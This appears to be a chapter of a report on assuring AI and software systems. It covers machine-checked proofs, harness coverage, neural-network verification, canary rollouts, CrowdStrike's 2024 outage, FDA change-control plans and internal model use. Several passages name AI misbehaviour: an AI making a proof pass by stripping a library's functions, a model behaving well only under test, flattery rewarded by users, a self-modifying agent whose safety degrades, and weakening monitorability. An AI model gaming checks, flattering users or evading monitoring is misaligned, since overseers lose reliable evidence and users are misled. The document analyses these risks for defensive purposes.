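*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes more proofs than anyone could read. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that nobody needs to read them, because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. The checker doesn't prevent bad changes to the program, however. For example, Claude could have made a library impossible to crash by removing most of what it does. The project therefore penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs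 a repair affected, and recorded all repairs for auditing.

The theorem guarantees less about a library than "verified" suggests, because the proof covers only the particular way the harness uses that library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens a source, reads from it once and closes it, and a proof can show that this never fails. But the library checks the size of each request against the total amount of data rather than the amount left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

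To measure the gap, Lim and colleagues counted how many of a library's public functions its harness uses. They also wrote new harnesses that make every legal sequence of calls they could identify. The table compares the two for six real libraries.

| Library | Purpose | Functions in the original harness | Functions in the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | Compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 | Compression | 33.3% | 100% |
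| zstd | Compression | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap | Capturing network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON | Reading structured text | 6.5% | 100% |
| pupnp | Connecting devices on a network | 0.8% | 99.6% |

Across 29 libraries, the average rose from 22.1% to 89.3%. The count may understate how much code the existing proofs cover, because a function that the harness calls can call others. The theorems for the new harnesses are much harder to prove, and nobody has yet proved them. A proof would need an invariant that holds after any legal sequence of calls, rather than following one fixed sequence. In the invented library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the data. Lim and colleagues found new bugs when they used the new harnesses for ordinary fuzzing, so the harnesses helped behavioural testing before any proof about them existed.

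Like fuzzing, a proof that a program never crashes can miss faults such as the leap-year one. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

Proofs can exclude logic bugs if somebody specifies the correct behaviour. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its data format, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents proved, among other things, that the encryption in the library behind the messaging app Signal has forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof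 depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

A mistake in those 26,000 lines could make the whole guarantee misleading. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but Lim and colleagues reach the same conclusion. In their *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents wrote the proofs for part of another compression library while people kept control of the specifications.

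### Neural networks

A neural network is harder to verify than ordinary code. Its behaviour comes from large numbers of learned weights, and for most of its tasks nobody can write down exactly what the right output is.

Verification has worked best on small networks with a precisely defined task. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 hidden units and took five numbers as input, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed. They proved, for example, that within stated ranges for all five numbers, one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

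The difficulty comes from the hidden units. Each one calculates a number and outputs it if it is positive, or outputs zero if it is not. With 300 units, there are up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of these two cases. Katz and colleagues found a way to avoid checking most of them, but they also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

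Faster methods calculate a range of possible values for each unit instead. If the range for the final output contains nothing unsafe, the network is safe for those inputs. But the ranges can be much too wide. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, x) is always zero, but for x between −1 and 1, a method that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors tend to grow from layer to layer, so these methods may fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

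Later tools handle far larger networks, mostly by proving narrower properties. A typical proof shows that no tiny change to the pixels of one photograph will change the label a network gives it. This covers more variations than anyone could test, but it does not show that the label is right or that other photographs would keep their labels under similar changes. This kind of specification also suits language models poorly, because adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse what the user wants.

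In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for small networks, built like language models, that pick the largest of several numbers. This is still far from a proof about a chatbot. Using more of their knowledge of how a network works made the proofs shorter, but small approximation errors added up and weakened the guarantees.

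Engineers can avoid some of the problem by verifying the ordinary code around a model. Suppose a shopping agent can spend money only through a separate payment program with a limit of £100. Engineers can prove that the program enforces the limit for every request the model could make, without proving anything about the model. The guarantee still holds after any change to the agent's weights or memory, provided that the agent can't modify the payment program. The specification still needs care, because a limit on each payment would allow ten payments of £90.

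### Can anyone specify what "safe" means?

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees to much more capable AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

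Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to models of the world, not to the world. Engineers can describe a processor almost completely, because other engineers designed it to follow exact rules. They have no comparable description of a human body or a society. For example, to prove that a laboratory agent will never design a harmful molecule, engineers would need a model that predicts what every molecule does in the body. If the model wrongly treats a harmful molecule as harmless, the agent could design that molecule even though the proof is valid.

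Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be imperfect. Where the science is uncertain, a cautious model can include several competing theories and give a range of probabilities. In the laboratory example, it could treat every unfamiliar molecule as dangerous. The agent would then be much safer, but it could not discover new drugs. The disagreement is largely about whether a model can be cautious enough to be reliable and still permit useful work. For a payment limit, it clearly can. For a general assistant, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a research programme but give no working example.

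Writing the specification is a separate difficulty that better science would not remove. To prove that a chatbot is not sycophantic, developers would first need an exact definition of sycophancy that distinguishes flattery from deserved praise. Substituting a more convenient definition could make matters worse. If OpenAI had defined a good answer as one that users approve of, a proof that GPT-4o met this standard could have certified the version the company had to withdraw.

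## What does staged rollout catch, and what does it miss?

Staged rollout means releasing a new version to a few users first and widening the release only if nothing goes wrong. It is good at catching faults that soon cause obvious failures in ordinary use, such as crashes. It often misses faults that are triggered only after the last stage, and it cannot reverse all the harm that the first group suffers. A system that keeps changing may also come to differ from the version that went through the stages.

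### A small group first

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the procedure for an online service:

1. Engineers send a small share of the traffic to the new version. The rest, called the control, stays on the old one.
2. For a fixed period, they compare the two on a few measures, such as how often requests fail and how long answers take.
3. If the new version does worse by more than an agreed margin, they return its users to the old one, a step known as rollback.
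4. Otherwise, they give the new version a larger share and compare again, until it handles everything.

Engineers call the first group the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas.

In Google's example, the new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. The error rate for the whole service is only 1%, which engineers might mistake for an unrelated problem. Measuring each version's error rate separately makes the fault obvious. Google also warns against switching everyone at once and comparing the results with last week's, because people use a service differently on different days.

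A staged rollout is still a behavioural test, but its inputs come from real use. A model is also less able to behave well only during the test, because the first users are as real as the later ones. Charles Ofria solved his problem with the Avida organisms in a similar way, by measuring them in the main population. The first group of users still has to resemble the rest. Google notes that performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet time of day may miss them.

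Engineers can test a new version without exposing users to it by sending it a copy of each request and discarding its replies. OpenAI's deployment simulation does something similar with past conversations. Copying requests works less well when they have lasting effects. For example, a new version of a payment system could charge every customer a second time.

Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. The food-delivery company CloudKitchens uses them for over 80% of its service releases. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen recommend canary releases as a safeguard against bad AI-written code. They had not yet seen code quality fall at CloudKitchens, and they credit careful human inspection for this.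 Other companies may not be able to rely on such inspection, since human review became less common at the company He and colleagues studied.

### How large and how long should the first stage be?

Suppose a fault spoils one use in a million, and the first stage covers 100,000 uses. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

About nine times in ten, the stage shows no failures and the release goes ahead. If the service then handles a billion uses a day, the fault causes about 1,000 failures a day.

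A larger first stage reveals the fault sooner but exposes more people while engineers react. The table assumes a billion uses a day across both versions, and one day between the first failure and the rollback.

| Share of traffic on the new version | Average wait for the first failure | Further failures before the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 days | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 day | 1 |
| 1% | 2.4 hours | 10 |
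| 10% | 14 minutes | 100 |
| 100% | 1.4 minutes | 1,000 |

The first failure comes after a million uses on average, whatever the size of the stage. Staging therefore does not prevent that failure, but it does prevent most of the failures that would have followed while engineers were reacting.

These waits are too short when one failure is not enough to raise the alarm. Suppose the old version already fails on one request in 1,000, and the new failures look the same. To have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, engineers need about 32,000 requests to each version. They need 2.3 million to detect a 10% rise, and about 22 billion to detect one extra failure per million requests. In practice, they will notice a one-in-a-million fault only if its failures look different from the usual ones.

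Checking more measures catches more kinds of fault but produces more false alarms. With twelve independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of sound releases would set off at least one alarm. Google suggests using perhaps a dozen measures at most, and warns that engineers may ignore or disable an unreliable check.

Different stages can catch different problems. Spotify, which offers a rollout tool, describes a first stage that usually lasts between a few hours and a day. That is enough to detect a fivefold rise in crashes but not a subtle change. Later stages, at 10%, 50% and 100% of users, provide enough data for finer comparisons.

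A team that releases every day cannot keep each version in its first stage for a week unless it tests several at once, which Google advises against because the versions' effects can get mixed up. Delay can also do harm. If an update blocks an attack that hits 1,000 customers a day, keeping it at 1% of customers for ten days allows about 9,900 attacks that an immediate release would have prevented.

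### The update that CrowdStrike did not stage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that made more than 8 million Windows computers restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company released new versions of its main program, the sensor, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second kind, called Rapid Response Content, consisted of rules specifying which suspicious activity the sensor should look for. CrowdStrike designed these rules for quick responses to new threats and released them without stages, after checking them with a program called the Content Validator.

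The 19 July update contained new rules, but the underlying fault was in sensor version 7.11, which had been in general release since 28 February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the sequence:

1. The definition of a new type of rule listed 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20.
2. Tests did not reveal the mismatch, because every test rule accepted anything as the 21st value and the sensor never had to read it. The same was true of the four rules of this type that CrowdStrike released in March and April.
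3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required something specific in the 21st value. The validator approved it because it, too, assumed that there would be 21 values.
4. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list of 20. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, so the error crashed the whole computer.

The validator checked rules against the definition without running them in the sensor, so it repeated the definition's mistake.

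CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again.

A first stage would almost certainly have exposed this fault. Computers crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain kind of notification, and a crash is easy to detect. If CrowdStrike had sent the rule to 1% of the affected computers and then stopped, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. Testing the rule on a few machines before release would probably have exposed the fault too.

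But the fault had already passed through one staged rollout, when CrowdStrike released the sensor. No stage could have exposed it then, because no rule yet used the 21st value. Staying a version or two behind did not protect customers either, if their version was 7.11 or later. A self-modifying agent has the same weakness, since a new note or tool it saves can trigger an old fault in its unchanged program.

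CrowdStrike now tests every new rule and releases it to successively larger groups, waiting after each one to see the effects. Customers can choose when they receive the rules. The company also made the sensor check the length of its list, which prevents this particular crash whatever the rules contain.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Regulators face a similar problem with medical devices that change after approval, because the evidence they reviewed concerns an earlier version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

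FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assess their effects.

Under FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance, manufacturers should set the pass mark in advance and keep the test data separate from the training data. They should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original guards against bio-creep, the slow build-up of small losses. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not install the change, but it may repeat the test if the cause turns out to be unrelated to the plan.

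A plan can include automatic changes, even continuous ones, and changes that differ between hospitals. FDA suggests clear limits on automatic changes and expects manufacturers to monitor their devices in use. But it recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining a model on more scans of the same kind could meet that condition, but a coding agent that may rewrite any part of itself could not, because nobody can list its changes in advance.

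Other countries may adopt similar rules. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published its own guidance on predetermined change control plans for software (Medmarc, *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026).

FDA is also considering how to regulate devices based on generative AI. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it asks for comments but does not propose any policy changes. One question is whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). For example, manufacturers might repeat the original tests at intervals or have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs.

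Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device manufacturers obtain approval, supports less testing before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that monitoring catches failures that no study before release could predict. This is a good reason to monitor but a weaker reason to test less beforehand, because monitoring finds a fault only after patients have encountered it. The exchange makes most sense for devices whose mistakes a clinician can notice and correct in time.

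Some changes are also outside the manufacturer's control, such as when a device uses another company's language model and that company updates it. The law firm Katten notes that monitoring may therefore have to cover the underlying model as well as the device. Innolitics has proposed repeating a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes. FDA has made guidance on AI a priority for its 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

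### Faults that get past every stage

A two-week rollout that starts on a random date has only about a 1% chance of including 29 February. Even if it does, the subscription service's leap-year fault will not cut off any customer until a year later. An attacker who knows about a backdoor can also wait to use it until everyone has the new version.

Rollback restores the old program but may not undo what the new one did. If the subscription company withdrew its program on 1 March, the bad dates would remain in its database. Google's calculation of the harm from a canary counts only failed requests, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks. A smaller first group limits how many people's data can leak, but rollback cannot make leaked data private again.

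The two versions can also interfere with each other. Suppose the new version of the subscription program handles 1% of sign-ups, while the old version runs nightly billing for everyone. The new version stores a bad date and the old one later fails to find it, so the failure counts against the old version. Google therefore recommends checking both versions against fixed standards as well as comparing them with each other.

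A measure can improve while a fault does damage, as when users approved of GPT-4o's flattery in OpenAI's A/B test. Monitoring during a rollout also depends on the system's behaviour staying legible, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls monitorability. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that monitorability is weakening in many respects.

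If a system modifies itself, the version that everyone uses may also differ from the one in the trial. If a company gives a self-modifying agent to 1,000 customers for two weeks, the company soon has 1,000 different agents, each with its own memory, and later customers' agents will develop differently again. The trial tests the starting version and its update rule together, but only for as many updates as those agents have made. For example, a trial of 40 rounds would have found nothing wrong with the simulated customer-service agent whose safety collapsed between rounds 50 and 60.

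The company could keep the first group running ahead of everyone else, so that its agents always have the longest histories. Faults that depend on the number of updates would then tend to appear there first, though faults that depend on one customer's unusual tasks might not. Or the company could freeze the agents and release their changes in batches, each rolled out in stages, as CrowdStrike now does with its rules. The agents would learn more slowly, but each customer would receive a version that had already been tested.

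### Internal use as an unannounced first stage

Many software companies use a new version themselves before releasing it, as CrowdStrike did with its sensor. AI companies do this too, sometimes with models that outsiders do not know about. If 2,000 employees each used a new model 100 times a day, after 15 days and 3 million uses they would have a 95% chance of having encountered a fault that occurs once in a million uses.

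That calculation applies only to faults that are equally common in the employees' own work. Programmers at an AI company may seldom ask a work tool for personal advice, for example, so they are unlikely to find faults in its advice. They may also use a different version from their customers. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code before the release that made it lose its old reasoning, but did not find the bug.

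Starting a rollout with a small group of employees can also be risky, because they may give the model access to the company's code and computer systems. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, a faulty internal model could introduce faulty code into the company's products, or into the training of its next model, before any customer used the internal model. Withdrawing the model would not remove that code, so engineers would also have to check what the model had written.

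Outsiders cannot assess the first stage of a rollout, internal use, if they do not know it is happening. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes independently verified reports on how much companies' models can reason without writing the reasoning down. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including those used only internally. Evaluators would not need to see the models' designs. Interviews with employees, and a way for employees to report misconduct to the evaluators, could be enough. The reports would help outsiders judge how easy the models are to monitor, but would not reveal what had gone wrong in internal use. To reveal that, companies would also have to disclose incidents involving unreleased models.
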